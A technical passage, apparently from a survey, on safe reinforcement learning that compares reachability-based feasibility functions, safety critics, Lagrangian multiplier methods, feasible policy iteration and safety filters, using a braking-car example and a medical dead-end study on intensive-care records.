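Suppose the data contain a car that coasts from (6 m, 10 m/s) to (5 m, 10 m/s). With γ = 0.99 and accurate values at the next state, the target for coasting is 0.22, so coasting is unsafe. In another transition, the car brakes fully from the same state and reaches (5 m, 9 m/s), which gives a target of −0.72. The learner can distinguish the two actions without a model of how braking changes speed.

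In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a feasibility function on recordings of a real vehicle driven at its limits. Their constraint function combines the distance to an obstacle with a limit on skidding, because a manoeuvre that misses the obstacle may still make the car spin. They also prove that this form of the recursion is a contraction.

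When the recordings are fixed, the network may give an unrealistically low value to an action that never occurs in the data, and the minimum over all actions will then be that erroneous value. To avoid searching over all actions, Jiang and colleagues train a second network, V(x), on the values of recorded actions only, with more weight on actions whose G is below the current V. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and two equally common actions have values of −1 and 3, V settles at −0.6, compared with an ordinary average of 1 and a minimum of −1. As the larger weight approaches 1, V approaches the lowest value among the recorded actions.

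The theoretical recursion of Jiang and colleagues assumes the worst possible disturbance, but this training target uses whichever next state was recorded. If the same action led to different results, the squared error pulls G towards their average. As explained for random dynamics, an average of F can hide a rare but serious violation. Jiang and colleagues report that their complete method reached the goal more often and kept larger safety margins than the comparison methods, both in simulation and with a real vehicle on slippery roads. These results measure the driving policy, so they are only indirect evidence about the accuracy of F.

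### Two recursions proposed in 2026

An early version of *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises Fisac and colleagues for adding the discount ad hoc. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, by Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, had proposed another discounted formulation with a unique solution, but it also only approximates the original reachability problem.

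In July 2026, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, proposed a recursion that keeps the sign of F correct for every γ. They start from an existing value function that multiplies each future constraint value by a discount. They develop the theory for reaching a target and note that it carries over to avoiding one. For the stepwise car, the avoidance version is

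F(x) = max{h(x), γ minᵤ F(x′)}

The recursion's solution is the largest value of γᵗh(xₜ) along the best trajectory. Since γᵗ is positive, discounting can shrink a violation but never turn it into a safe value. The recursion is also a contraction, so it has only one solution.

The table compares the true F with the two discounted versions for γ = 0.9.

| State | True F | Fisac and colleagues | El-Hajj and colleagues |
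|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m, 10 m/s | 1.50 | −0.28 | 0.54 |
| 5.5 m, 10 m/s | 0 | −1.78 | 0 |
| 8 m, 10 m/s | −2.50 | −4.28 | 0 |

The new recursion classifies all three states correctly, but it loses the margin of feasible states. Over an infinite horizon, the discount shrinks every negative h towards zero, so all feasible states have a value of 0. A network that overestimates this value by 0.01 would then classify a car 100 m from the obstacle as infeasible. A 1 m violation 100 steps away has a value of only 0.00003, which a network can hardly distinguish from zero. A finite horizon keeps some of the margin. With γ = 0.9 and ten steps, the value at (8 m, 10 m/s) is −0.87.

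El-Hajj and colleagues tested the recursion on two small systems. The first was a double integrator that had to reach a target, which it can do from every state, so this test has no boundary to check. The second was a Dubins car, which moves at constant speed and can only steer. It had to avoid a circular region, and the learned boundary closely matched one computed on a grid. Both tests used known dynamics to simulate every action from each sampled state, so they do not show how well the method learns from recorded transitions. The researchers also leave open whether training converges with a neural network, because fitting the network between updates can destroy the contraction.

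Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, followed in October with a recursion that combines task reward and safety in one value. Without disturbances and in this report's sign convention, it is

Q(x, u) = (1−γ) min{r, −h(x)} + γ min{r + maxᵤ′ Q(x′, u′), −F(x, u)}

where r is the reward and F(x, u) measures the safety of the current policy after action u. The second minimum caps the expected reward at the safety margin −F. An action that leads to a violation has a negative margin, so a high reward cannot make it attractive.

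The safety part is still Fisac and colleagues' recursion, applied to a single policy, and the safe set is exact only as γ approaches 1. Rao and colleagues claim that the new recursion preserves the best reward obtainable without ever leaving the feasible set. They prove this for finitely many states and under several conditions, including that learning ends close to a safe solution.

The cap must also not reduce the reward of safe actions, so the designer multiplies h by a large factor K. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, K must be at least 101/δ, where δ is the smallest margin that the policies in question keep in any feasible state. For the braking car, δ is zero because the car may stop exactly at the obstacle. No finite K is large enough in that case, although the lost reward can approach zero as K grows.

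Rao and colleagues tested a neural-network version on 11 simulated tasks with walking robots and an inverted pendulum, while an opponent disturbed the system. Across 1,500 test runs per task, the highest average cost was 0.03, on one of the hopper tasks. A standard Lagrangian method averaged 0.97 on the same task and earned a third of the reward. Eight of the 11 tasks only limit a robot's speed. A robot can often slow down within a few steps, so these tasks probably have few states from which a violation is unavoidable long before it happens. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds once neural networks replace exact values.

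### Safety critics

Many systems provide only a yes-or-no signal, such as whether the robot has fallen. A safety critic is a network that estimates the probability of a future violation from this signal. With c(x) equal to 1 for a violating state and 0 otherwise, its usual target is

y = c(x) + (1 − c(x)) γ p(x′, u′)

where u′ is the action that the current policy takes next. Without a discount, p would be the probability that this policy ever violates the constraint. With one, it is the policy's constraint decay function, so a later violation counts less.

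*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2021) uses such a critic to switch between two policies. It first trains the critic on recorded violations, then keeps updating it as the robot learns. If the critic's estimate for a proposed action exceeds a threshold ε, a recovery policy trained to minimize that estimate takes over. On six simulated tasks and a physical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, the method achieved a better balance of successes and violations than the five earlier methods in the comparison.

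The threshold and the discount factor together determine how far ahead the critic can detect a violation. A violation that is certain to occur in N steps has a value of γᴺ, which exceeds the threshold only if N is small enough. The table uses a threshold of ε = 0.1.

| γ | Value at (4 m, 10 m/s), collision in 6 steps | Value at (5.4 m, 10 m/s), collision in 10 steps | Furthest certain violation above the threshold |
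|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 3 steps |
| 0.6 | 0.047 | 0.006 | 4 steps |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 21 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 229 steps |

With the discounts of 0.5 and 0.6 that Thomas and colleagues used for their comparison methods, the critic would accept both states even though a collision is certain. With a much lower threshold, the critic would reject them, but then small errors in the network would cause false alarms.

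Designers still choose short discounts because the critic evaluates the current policy rather than the best one. Early in training, that policy may eventually crash from almost everywhere. If it has a 1 percent chance of a violation at every step, the critic's value is about 0.50 with γ = 0.99, and every state exceeds the threshold. With γ = 0.6, the value is about 0.02, and the critic flags only states in immediate danger. This lets the learner keep exploring, but the critic misses many of the states that a feasibility function should find.

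The critic's errors can also be one-sided, because a policy tends to select actions whose risk the critic underestimates. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) counters this by raising the risk estimates for actions the policy proposes relative to those in the data. The policy draws a new action whenever the estimate is above the threshold. Raising the estimates makes false-feasible errors less likely but can exclude safe actions that the learner has not tried yet. In simulated navigation, manipulation and walking tasks, the method had considerably fewer failures during training than earlier methods, with comparable task performance.

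A yes-or-no signal also discards information about near misses. If a car stops 0.1 m from the obstacle, the critic receives only zeros, so it cannot show where the danger lies until the data contain a collision. A learner that records distances can use near misses to locate the danger before any collision occurs.

Under random dynamics, however, averaging probabilities does not hide rare violations the way averaging distances can. A critic therefore suits systems with substantial randomness if its discount horizon is long enough and its data contain enough violations.

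### The safety paradox

As a policy becomes safer, it produces fewer violations, which leaves less data for estimating where violations occur. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) calls this the safety paradox. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a policy that finds more reward also collects more data about how to obtain it.

Their analysis uses the constraint decay function of a policy, the average of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps to the first violation. Suppose the learner estimates F at one state by averaging K independent runs. If N has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected relative error is at most

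|ln γ| σ/√K + (ln γ)² σ²/γ^μ

A safer policy takes longer to reach a violation, so μ rises and γ^μ falls. Under further assumptions, σ also rises, and both terms then grow.

A random walk shows why σ rises. Suppose a system is 10 steps from a violation, and each step moves it one closer with probability p and one further away otherwise. With p = 0.9, the violation comes after 12.5 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7. With the safer p = 0.6, the average is 50 steps and the standard deviation about 35. Yang and colleagues give the same example, but their variance formula mistakenly multiplies by the square of the starting distance instead of the distance itself. The variance rises as p falls under either formula.

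The bound greatly overstates how much the error grows. With γ = 0.97 and 100 runs, the bound is about 2 percent for μ = 10 and σ = 3, and more than 1,700 percent for μ = 100 and σ = 30. If N is roughly normally distributed, the actual expected relative errors are about 0.7 percent and 9 percent. F is also about ten times smaller in the second case, so the absolute error, which matters when a learner compares F with a fixed threshold, rises only from about 0.005 to 0.007.

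The result about σ applies only to states that are far from the violation and from which both policies eventually violate the constraint, and only when each step is at least as likely to approach the violation as not. If the car follows a fixed policy without randomness, N does not vary and the bound is zero. The practical concern is that training data with almost no violations gives a network little signal for predicting them.

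Yang and colleagues' remedy, feasible dual policy iteration (FDPI), adds a second policy trained to violate the constraints. This policy maximises its own constraint decay function, while a limit keeps it close to the main policy. In the car example, the second policy would brake a little too late where the main policy would brake in time, so the data would include collisions from states that the main policy nearly visits. When more than 95 percent of recent states appear feasible, the second policy collects half of the new data, and the total amount of data stays the same.

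The mixed data no longer show how often the main policy visits each state. FDPI corrects this with importance sampling, which gives each sample from the second policy a weight. The weight is the product, over all actions taken so far in the run, of

(probability under the main policy) / (probability under the second policy)

If the main policy were half as likely as the other policy to choose each action, a sample reached after ten actions would have a weight of about 0.001. Because the weight shrinks so quickly, the most useful samples, those just before a violation, may count for very little. The limit on the difference between the policies reduces this problem but does not remove it, since at the limit used in the experiments, the typical factor for a single action could be as low as 0.007. The weight is also approximate, because it ignores every way of reaching a state except the recorded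 path.

FDPI classifies an action as feasible if its estimated value is at most 0.1. The exact value for a feasible action is zero, but a network that learns from non-negative targets almost always predicts something slightly higher. With the discount factor of 0.97 used in the experiments, this threshold lets FDPI detect a violation that is certain to occur up to 75 steps ahead.

Yang and colleagues tested FDPI on 14 simulated tasks in which robots had to avoid hazards or respect speed limits. Violations made up less than 1 percent of the stored data in nearly all tasks without the second policy, and adding it made the share about ten times higher in most tasks. With the second policy, the feasibility function's errors were also more tightly centred on zero on the four tasks where they measured its accuracy. The table compares the algorithm with and without the second policy on four tasks.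 The cost is the average number of violating steps per episode near the end of training.

| Task | Cost without | Cost with | Reward without | Reward with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach a goal | 0.61 | 0.09 | 26.5 | 25.8 |
| Point robot, push a box | 0.78 | 0.44 | 19.1 | 22.7 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 0.09 | 0.01 | 5,351 | 5,270 |
| Walker, speed limit | 0.01 | 0.00 | 2,787 | 2,620 |

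Averaged over all 14 tasks, FDPI had the lowest cost of the nine algorithms compared, and its reward was almost equal to the highest. The differences on individual tasks are less certain, since each result comes from five training runs. On the box-pushing task, the variation between runs was larger than the improvement.

The second policy also needs limits on when it is used and how much it differs from the first. In a test on eight tasks, starting to use it once half of the states appeared feasible raised the cost, relative to an algorithm that ignores safety, from 0.003 to 0.020. Doubling the permitted difference between the two policies raised it to 0.060. Both results fit the explanation that strongly mismatched data are hard to correct.

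A policy that deliberately crashes is acceptable only in a simulator, and Yang and colleagues say their method is for training in simulation before deployment. A learner on a physical robot would need either existing records of violations or a constraint function that gives useful values without any violations.

### Medical dead-ends

In intensive care, researchers can't use a simulator or an experiment to find out what a dangerous treatment would have done. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses only hospital records. It defines a medical dead-end as a condition in which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. If death is the constraint violation, a dead-end is a safe-but-infeasible state.

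Their method learns two value functions, both without a discount:

- Q_D gives a reward of −1 for death and 0 otherwise. Under the best later treatment, −Q_D(x, u) is the lowest possible probability of death after treatment u.
- Q_R gives a reward of +1 for recovery and 0 otherwise. It is the highest possible probability of recovery after treatment u.

In a dead-end, the true value of Q_D is −1 and the true value of Q_R is 0 for every treatment. If every patient eventually either dies or recovers, the two functions contain the same information, because Q_R = 1 + Q_D. But learned functions contain errors, so Fatemi and colleagues train them separately and use Q_R to confirm Q_D. If a state looks dangerous according to only one function, the estimate may be poor.

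They also derive a rule for avoiding dead-ends. If a treatment leads to a dead-end with probability λ, a policy should choose it with probability at most 1 − λ. The rule

π(x, u) ≤ 1 + Q_D(x, u)

ensures this, where π(x, u) is the probability of choosing treatment u. For example, if Q_D is −0.3, the policy may choose the treatment at most 70 percent of the time. The policy doesn't need to know which of the later states are dead-ends, because Q_D already includes their risk. The rule is a minimum requirement, though, and still allows a treatment with a 30 percent risk of death when a safer one is available.

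Learned values rarely reach exactly −1 or 0, so the method raises a warning when both functions fall below less extreme thresholds. With thresholds of −0.2 and 0.8, a warning means an estimated risk of death above 20 percent and an estimated chance of recovery below 80 percent. Fatemi and colleagues use two levels, a yellow flag for high risk and a red flag for very high risk. Death may still be avoidable at either level. The thresholds determine the balance between late warnings and false alarms.

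The records came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. Fatemi and colleagues selected patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and divided their stays into four-hour steps. At each step, the treatment was one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. A separate network condensed each patient's measurements and earlier treatments into a state, because a single set of measurements does not describe the patient's condition well enough.

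Warnings were more common for patients who later died than for survivors, and they became more frequent as death approached. Fatemi and colleagues estimated that about 3 percent of the patients who died had entered a dead-end up to 48 hours before death. They also judged that about 12 percent of the treatments given to patients who died were harmful.

These figures are estimates from the learned functions, and the records cannot confirm them directly. A death shows only that one sequence of treatments failed, just as a collision shows only that one policy did. Confirming a dead-end would require knowing the results of all the treatments the patient did not receive. The higher warning rate among patients who died shows that the method detects severe illness, which is a weaker result than detecting unavoidable death.

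Doctors give stronger drugs to sicker patients, and they may base that choice on information that the records omit. The learned functions can then attribute the effects of the illness to the treatment. Similarly, if doctors stop active treatment for certain patients and those patients die, the data contain few examples of what continued treatment could have achieved, and the patients' condition may look like a dead-end.

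*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) extends the method by learning a distribution of outcomes and basing warnings on the worst part of it. The original functions predict only an average outcome, which can look acceptable even when the evidence includes very bad possibilities. On intensive-care data, the new version gave warnings 10 hours earlier on average and increased detection by 20 percent. A more pessimistic estimate gives earlier warnings, so the method's value in a hospital also depends on how many survivors it flags and whether doctors can still change the outcome when the warning arrives.

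## Training a policy with the feasibility estimate

A feasibility function separates feasible states from infeasible ones, but the learner still needs a rule for using it. Many methods use a two-part objective:

- In a feasible state, choose the action with the highest long-term reward among those that lead to another feasible state.
- In an infeasible state, ignore reward and choose the action that makes the coming violation as small as possible.

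In their 2023 paper on feasible policy iteration, Yang and colleagues define the first part as finding the policy with the highest value in the feasible states, among all policies that stay safe from every one of those states.

### Why one objective is not enough

At (4 m, 10 m/s), every action leads to another infeasible state, so the first rule excludes them all. If the learner then chooses by reward alone, the car coasts and reaches the obstacle's edge at 10 m/s, whereas full braking would have slowed it to 5 m/s by that point.

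The second rule works badly in feasible states. At (30 m, 10 m/s), full braking minimizes the reachability function, so the car stops 24.5 m short of the obstacle with an undiscounted reward of −1,000. Braking evenly over 59 steps would stop it exactly at the obstacle with a reward of about −170.

A weighted sum of reward and F works in both feasible and infeasible states only if the weight on F is very large. Suppose F is the constraint decay function, γ is 0.99 and a run ends at the collision. From (4 m, 10 m/s), coasting violates the constraint at step 5, and braking fully for the first four steps delays the violation to step 6. Braking lowers F from 0.951 to 0.941 but loses about 394 in discounted reward, so the policy brakes only if the weight exceeds about 41,000. In feasible states, a weight that large magnifies small errors in the estimate of F. A large penalty like SMBPO's can keep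 a policy out of infeasible states, but once the car is in one, the policy still trades safety against reward.

The choice of F also affects what the policy does before an unavoidable collision. After those four steps of full braking, the collision will come at step 6 whatever the car does. Further braking can't lower the constraint decay function, so a policy that minimises it need not keep braking, although the car is still moving at 6 m/s. Further braking does lower the reachability function, because each step of braking shortens the overshoot.

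### A multiplier for each state

Feasible Actor-Critic, the method of Ma and colleagues, gives each state its own Lagrange multiplier λ(x). Since a continuous system has infinitely many states, a neural network computes the multipliers. The policy maximises the average over starting states of

V(x) − λ(x) (C(x) − b)

where V(x) is the expected discounted reward from x, C(x) the expected discounted cost and b the limit on that cost. Training raises λ(x) where C(x) is above the limit and lowers it where C(x) is below. The final size of the multiplier then indicates what kind of state x is:

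| Multiplier | State |
|---|---|
| Zero | feasible, and the limit does not restrict the policy |
| Positive but finite | feasible, at the edge of what the limit allows |
| Growing without bound | infeasible |

A growing multiplier also produces the two-part objective automatically. Where λ(x) is zero, only reward counts, and where it is huge, only cost does.

In practice, the designer has to choose a finite threshold above which the multiplier is treated as infinite. Ma and colleagues used 2, based on the scale of their value functions. In one test episode, the multiplier rose above 2 when moving blocks were in a robot's way. The robot turned and waited, and the multiplier fell once the blocks had moved. They illustrate the indicator with two such episodes, which is too few to estimate its error rate. Their definition is also looser than the one used here, because a state counts as infeasible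 only if its expected discounted cost exceeds 10 under every policy. A robot can return from such a state to a feasible one, whereas it can return from a safe-but-infeasible state only after a violation.

A large multiplier can also come from slow learning. Suppose the policy crashes from (6 m, 10 m/s) during the first thousand updates and then learns to stop. During those updates, the state's multiplier grows about as fast as an infeasible state's. If the limit is zero and costs are never negative, C(x) − b is never below zero, so the multiplier stays large even though the state is feasible. A limit slightly above zero lets the multiplier fall once the policy has learned to stop.

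Ma and colleagues also give two theorems comparing their method with a limit on average cost. The first is that, if every starting state is feasible, any policy that meets the limit in each state also meets it on average. The second, which assumes convexity, is that limiting cost in each state gives at least as much reward as limiting the average. But limiting cost in each state leaves fewer policies to choose from, so the best reward can't be higher, and the two rewards must be equal if both theorems apply. In the obstacle tasks described earlier, the method earned less reward than the standard methods.

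Training a multiplier network is unstable. The multiplier reacts late to changes in the policy, so it first penalises too little and then too much. Raising λ for (5.4 m, 10 m/s) also raises it for similar states such as (5.6 m, 10 m/s), because a single network computes both. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* proposes two changes. The first adds a quadratic penalty, so that the policy minimises

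−J + average of [λ(x) m(x) + (ρ/2) m(x)²], with m(x) = max{F(x), −λ(x)/ρ}

where J is the expected reward and ρ is a penalty factor. The effective weight on a violation is now λ + ρF instead of λ. With λ = 2, ρ = 5 and F = 0.9, it is 6.5, so the policy feels a stronger penalty at once, before the multiplier has changed.

The second change concerns the network's training. The usual method nudges the network's parameters in the direction that raises λ where costs are too high, but the resulting change in λ(x) depends on the network's internal structure. The new method computes a target for each state,

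max{0, λ(x) + ρF(x)}

and fits the network to these targets by ordinary regression.

The paper proves that the multipliers converge and that any limit of the policies is optimal. The proof assumes that reward is concave and F convex in the policy, that the networks represent all functions exactly, and that a finite optimal multiplier exists. The last assumption fails if a share of the training states is infeasible, because the target rises by ρF at every update.

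The experiments covered eight simulated robot tasks, with five runs each. The method had the best overall combination of reward and cost, while Feasible Actor-Critic and the single-multiplier version oscillated. Replacing the regression with the usual parameter updates increased oscillation. In maps of the learned multipliers, the high-risk area around obstacles grew with the robot's speed, as it should, because a faster robot needs more distance to brake. The results appear only as plots, with no comparison to an exactly computed feasible set.

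The experiments also used a tolerance of 0.1 on F to avoid excessive caution. Like a safety critic's threshold, this tolerance can let a distant violation go undetected.

### Constraining the worst future violation

Reachability-constrained reinforcement learning, proposed in 2022, puts the limit on the reachability function instead of a cumulative cost. Ganai, Gong and colleagues, in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe its objective. If a starting state is feasible, the policy maximises reward subject to

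F(x) ≤ 0

where F(x) is the worst value of h along that policy's trajectory. If the starting state is infeasible, the policy minimises F(x). A multiplier network enforces the constraint.

This is the simplest form of the two-part objective, and it gives the right behaviour for the braking car in both kinds of state. Ganai and colleagues, who propose a competing method, point out several weaknesses. The most basic is that F depends only on the largest violation. Suppose the car could reverse and has come to rest 1.5 m past the obstacle's edge. F is 1.5 whether the car backs out or stays there forever, so minimizing F doesn't teach the policy to leave. The policy can also add any number of smaller violations without changing F, and safety improvements that don't reduce the largest violation produce no learning signal.

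The other weakness is that the method applies only to deterministic systems and policies. When the dynamics are random, a yes-or-no classification can label almost every state infeasible.

### Random dynamics and the return to safety

Ganai and colleagues replace the classification with a probability. Their method, Reachability Estimation for Safe Policy Optimization (RESPO), learns p(x), the probability that even the safest policy will violate the constraint from x. The policy maximises the average over starting states of

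(1 − p(x)) [V(x) − λC(x)] − p(x) C(x)

where C(x) adds up all future violations by size, with a discount. If p is 0, the policy maximises reward under a penalty for violations. If p is 1, only the violations count. In between, the objective blends the two.

The factor 1 − p also appears in the update of λ. Starts at (4 m, 10 m/s) have p = 1 and contribute nothing to the update, so they no longer raise the multiplier that applies to every other state. Partly risky states still raise it. In the earlier example with failing brakes, p is about 9.6 percent at (5.5 m, 10 m/s), and the update is proportional to (1 − p)C, which is positive there under every policy. If the training set contains enough such states, λ rises until it reaches the algorithm's maximum.

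Minimizing the sum of violations instead of the worst one encourages the policy to return to safety. Ganai and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic system with γ close enough to 1, the best policy returns to the feasible set whenever any policy can. That policy also has the smallest discounted sum of violations of any policy.

The condition on γ matters when the way out has a higher cost per step than staying. Suppose a robot is in a shallow hazard with a cost of 1 per step, and the only exit takes 20 steps through a deeper hazard with a cost of 3 per step. The discounted cost is 1/(1 − γ) for staying forever and 3(1 − γ²⁰)/(1 − γ) for leaving. With γ = 0.99, the total is about 55 for leaving and 100 for staying, so the robot leaves. With γ = 0.97, it is about 46 for leaving and 33 for staying, so the robot stays.

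p should describe the safest policy, but the data come from the current one. Ganai and colleagues address this by making the value functions learn fastest, followed by the policy, then p, then λ. If p learns too quickly, it describes the current policy and overstates the risk, and if it learns too slowly, λ grows large before p becomes useful. In their tests, making p learn 10 or 100 times faster or slower reduced the reward. They prove that the method converges to a locally optimal policy if the learning speeds follow this order, there are finitely many states and actions, and a single policy can avoid all violations from every starting state with p = 0.

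The researchers compared RESPO with seven other safe methods on six simulated tasks. On the cheetah task, RESPO had the highest reward of the safe methods and no violations. On a harder task, in which a robot presses buttons among moving obstacles, reachability-constrained learning got slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations as RESPO. RESPO did not eliminate violations on every task.

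To test the design further, the researchers kept p but measured safety by the worst violation instead of the sum, and costs became very high. They also compared the design with a standard Lagrangian method with a zero budget, which had few violations but earned almost no reward. This second result fits the argument for separate objectives, although the methods differ in other ways too.

### Feasible policy iteration

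The methods so far adjust the policy, F and the multipliers at the same time, so safety can get worse during training before it gets better. Feasible policy iteration, from Yang and colleagues, instead alternates between estimating F and improving the policy. Each round has three steps:

1. Compute the value function V of the current policy π.
2. Compute the feasibility function F of π. The states with F(x) ≤ 0 form its feasible set X.
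3. Update the policy separately inside and outside X.

Inside X, the new policy takes the action u that maximises

r(x, u) + γV(f(x, u)), subject to f(x, u) being in X

Outside X, it takes the action that minimises F(f(x, u)).

The new policy's feasible set always contains X, because every state in X satisfies the constraint and the new policy never leaves X once it is inside. Lowering F outside X may add more states to the feasible set.

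Suppose the braking car starts with a policy that always brakes at 5 m/s². At 10 m/s, this policy is safe from 10.5 m or more. Let F be the distance by which the car overshoots the obstacle's edge, or zero if it stops in time. From (8 m, 10 m/s), the first policy overshoots by 2.5 m. The update compares the possible next states, which are all 7 m from the obstacle. If the car brakes fully, its speed falls to 9 m/s, and the old policy would overshoot by 1.55 m from there. Any gentler action leaves a larger overshoot, so the new policy brakes fully until the car reaches a state from which the old policy can stop. After a single update, the minimum safe distance at 10 m/s falls from 10.5 m to 5.5 m, the true limit.

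At 30 m the first policy is already safe, so the update increases reward there by making the policy brake more gently. The update cannot use the newly safe states between 5.5 m and 10.5 m until the next round, when X includes them.

Yang and colleagues also prove that after k rounds, the largest error in F is at most γᵏ times the initial error. With γ = 0.99 and an initial error of at most 1, this guarantees an error below 0.1 after 230 rounds, although the car needed only one. The reward approaches the best possible without leaving the initial feasible set. Any later round can count as the starting point, so this target rises as the set grows.

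These guarantees require deterministic dynamics, finitely many states and actions, and exact calculations in all three steps. If an error in F puts an infeasible state into X, the updated policy may steer the car towards that state to gain reward, and the feasible set can shrink.

The neural-network version estimates the constraint decay function G(x, u) after each action and treats an action as feasible if G is below 0.1. For those actions, the policy maximises reward plus a logarithmic term,

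(1/t) log(0.1 − G(x, u))

which falls steeply as G approaches 0.1. The factor t increases during training, so the term gradually loses influence except very close to the limit. Elsewhere, the policy minimises G. Yang and colleagues argue that this keeps the intermediate policies feasible, but that depends on an accurate G. The threshold of 0.1 can also hide distant violations.

The neural version was tested on four control tasks, with episodes starting from a grid of feasible states. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a violation, averaged over three training runs. Constrained policy optimization, a standard method, limits the expected cost at every policy update. The barrier method uses hand-written barrier functions.

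| Method | Car following | Lane keeping | Pendulum | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible policy iteration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.9 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 4.2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Barrier functions | 4.2 | 0 | 8.7 | 31.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 8.7 | 2.9 | 100 |

Feasible policy iteration was the only method without violations on all four tasks. It also achieved 75 to 99 percent of a long-horizon planner's improvement in reward over a random policy. However, the percentages in the table are consistent with a grid of only about 15 to 24 starting states per task. Small regions that are infeasible under the policy could lie between those points.

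The method also kept violations near zero on four robot navigation tasks. In the 2026 paper on augmented multipliers, which shares two authors with this one, the method was too cautious on harder navigation tasks and lost reward. One possible cause is the sharp switch between objectives. If the network estimates G as 0.12 at (30 m, 10 m/s) instead of 0, the policy ignores reward there and minimises a risk that doesn't exist. The safety paradox makes this worse, because a safer policy produces fewer violations from which to correct G.

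### A safety filter around an ordinary learner

A different approach leaves safety out of the policy's objective. An ordinary algorithm trains the policy on the task, and a safety filter corrects the policy's unsafe actions. Critics usually object that the filter interferes with learning. A policy trained without the filter may keep proposing unsafe actions, and the repeated corrections can make the system alternate between two behaviours.

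The braking car shows this effect. Without a filter, the policy with the highest reward always coasts. When a filter replaces this policy's unsafe actions with full braking, a car starting at (8 m, 10 m/s) coasts for two steps, brakes fully for five, coasts for one, and brakes fully for another five. It stops exactly at the obstacle with an undiscounted reward of −1,000. Braking evenly for 15 steps would have stopped it in the same place with a reward of about −667.

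*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues) proves that this loss disappears if the policy trains with the filter in place. The paper treats the filter as part of the environment. When the policy proposes u, the system carries out the filtered action φ(x, u), and the learner receives the reward for that action. A policy that proposes coasting at 6 m then receives the −100 for full braking, so it can learn to brake earlier and more gently.

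Their theorem concerns a perfect filter, which always returns an action that keeps the system in the feasible set and never changes an action that already does. It has three parts:

- The system stays safe throughout training, whatever the learning algorithm does.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems with bounded rewards also converges with the filter.
- If the learned policy is within ε of the best reward in the filtered environment, then that policy with its filter is within ε of the best safe policy.

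The third part holds because a safe policy proposes only safe actions, which the filter leaves alone, so it earns the same reward in the filtered environment. Every policy in the filtered environment also carries out only safe actions, so none can earn more than the best safe policy.

The assumptions are strong. The perfect filter must exist before training starts, so someone must already know the feasible set. Every training run must begin inside that set, and the dynamics must not change. Safety must also be guaranteed, so in the earlier example with failing brakes, no moving car would be in the set.

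If the filter is too strict, the learner earns less reward because it can't use the feasible states that the filter rejects. A filter that is too permissive can let the car enter an infeasible state.

Oh and colleagues tested the approach on two Safety Gymnasium tasks in which a simulated wheeled robot either drove to a goal while avoiding pillars and walls or followed a circle as fast as possible inside a square wall. The system had more than 40 observed variables, too many for a grid, so they first learned a reachability function and a backup policy.

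The experiments compared two filters, one that checked the learned function directly and one that simulated the backup policy, as in model predictive shielding, with a standing robot as the known safe state. Over five training runs per task, the simulating filter had no violations. The filter that checked the learned function had some, but fewer than constrained policy optimization or an ordinary learner whose episodes ended at a violation.

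Both filtered learners earned at least as much reward as the other methods. On the circle task, the simulating filter led to clearly faster learning and the highest reward. According to the researchers, this is because fast driving near the wall causes many crashes, and the filter spared the learner this unproductive experience. The filter made less difference on the goal task, where the direct path is often safe.

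The zero violations depend on two favorable conditions. The filter could run the simulator itself, so its predictions had no model error, and a stopped robot was always safe. An aircraft in flight cannot safely stop. The violation counts also cover only the training of the task policy, not the earlier training of the backup policy.

### Filter or built-in feasibility

The filter's main advantage is that a mistake in the task policy can't cause a violation as long as the filter is correct. The same filter can be used for many tasks because it doesn't depend on the reward. But it needs a good feasibility estimate before training begins, and it must keep running after deployment.

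Methods that build feasibility into the policy start without such an estimate and learn F and the policy together. The finished policy can then act on its own. But these methods usually learn from violations, so training must take place in a simulator or another setting where violations do little harm. Errors in F also affect the policy directly, and no later check catches them.

The approaches differ most once the system is in an infeasible state. Oh and colleagues define the perfect filter only for feasible states, so their theorem does not cover this case. In practice, the backup policy takes over, and the outcome depends on how the designer trained it. A policy trained with the two-part objective, by contrast, has a specific goal in infeasible states. If strong disturbances can push a system out of its feasible set, that is a reason to train the policy or the backup policy on infeasible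 states too.

A designer can train a policy with the two-part objective and then add a filter. The filter helps most if it has a separate source of information, such as a simulation of the backup policy. If the filter and the policy use the same learned F, both will treat an infeasible state as feasible whenever F wrongly accepts it. Dyna-SAuR, described earlier, instead alternates between training the filter and training the task policy.

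### Training from a fixed dataset

With a fixed dataset, a search over all actions may pick one whose estimated risk is low only because of an error. Weighted imitation avoids this by training the policy to copy recorded actions, with more weight on those that are better under the two-part objective.

Suppose the data contain three actions at (6 m, 10 m/s): coasting, braking at 5 m/s² and full braking. Coasting leads to an infeasible state, so its weight is zero. Braking at 5 m/s² first requires full braking afterwards, for a total reward of −950, while full braking first allows slightly gentler braking afterwards, for a total of about −910. If the other two weights are proportional to exp(total reward/40), the policy copies full braking about 2.7 times as strongly as braking at 5 m/s².

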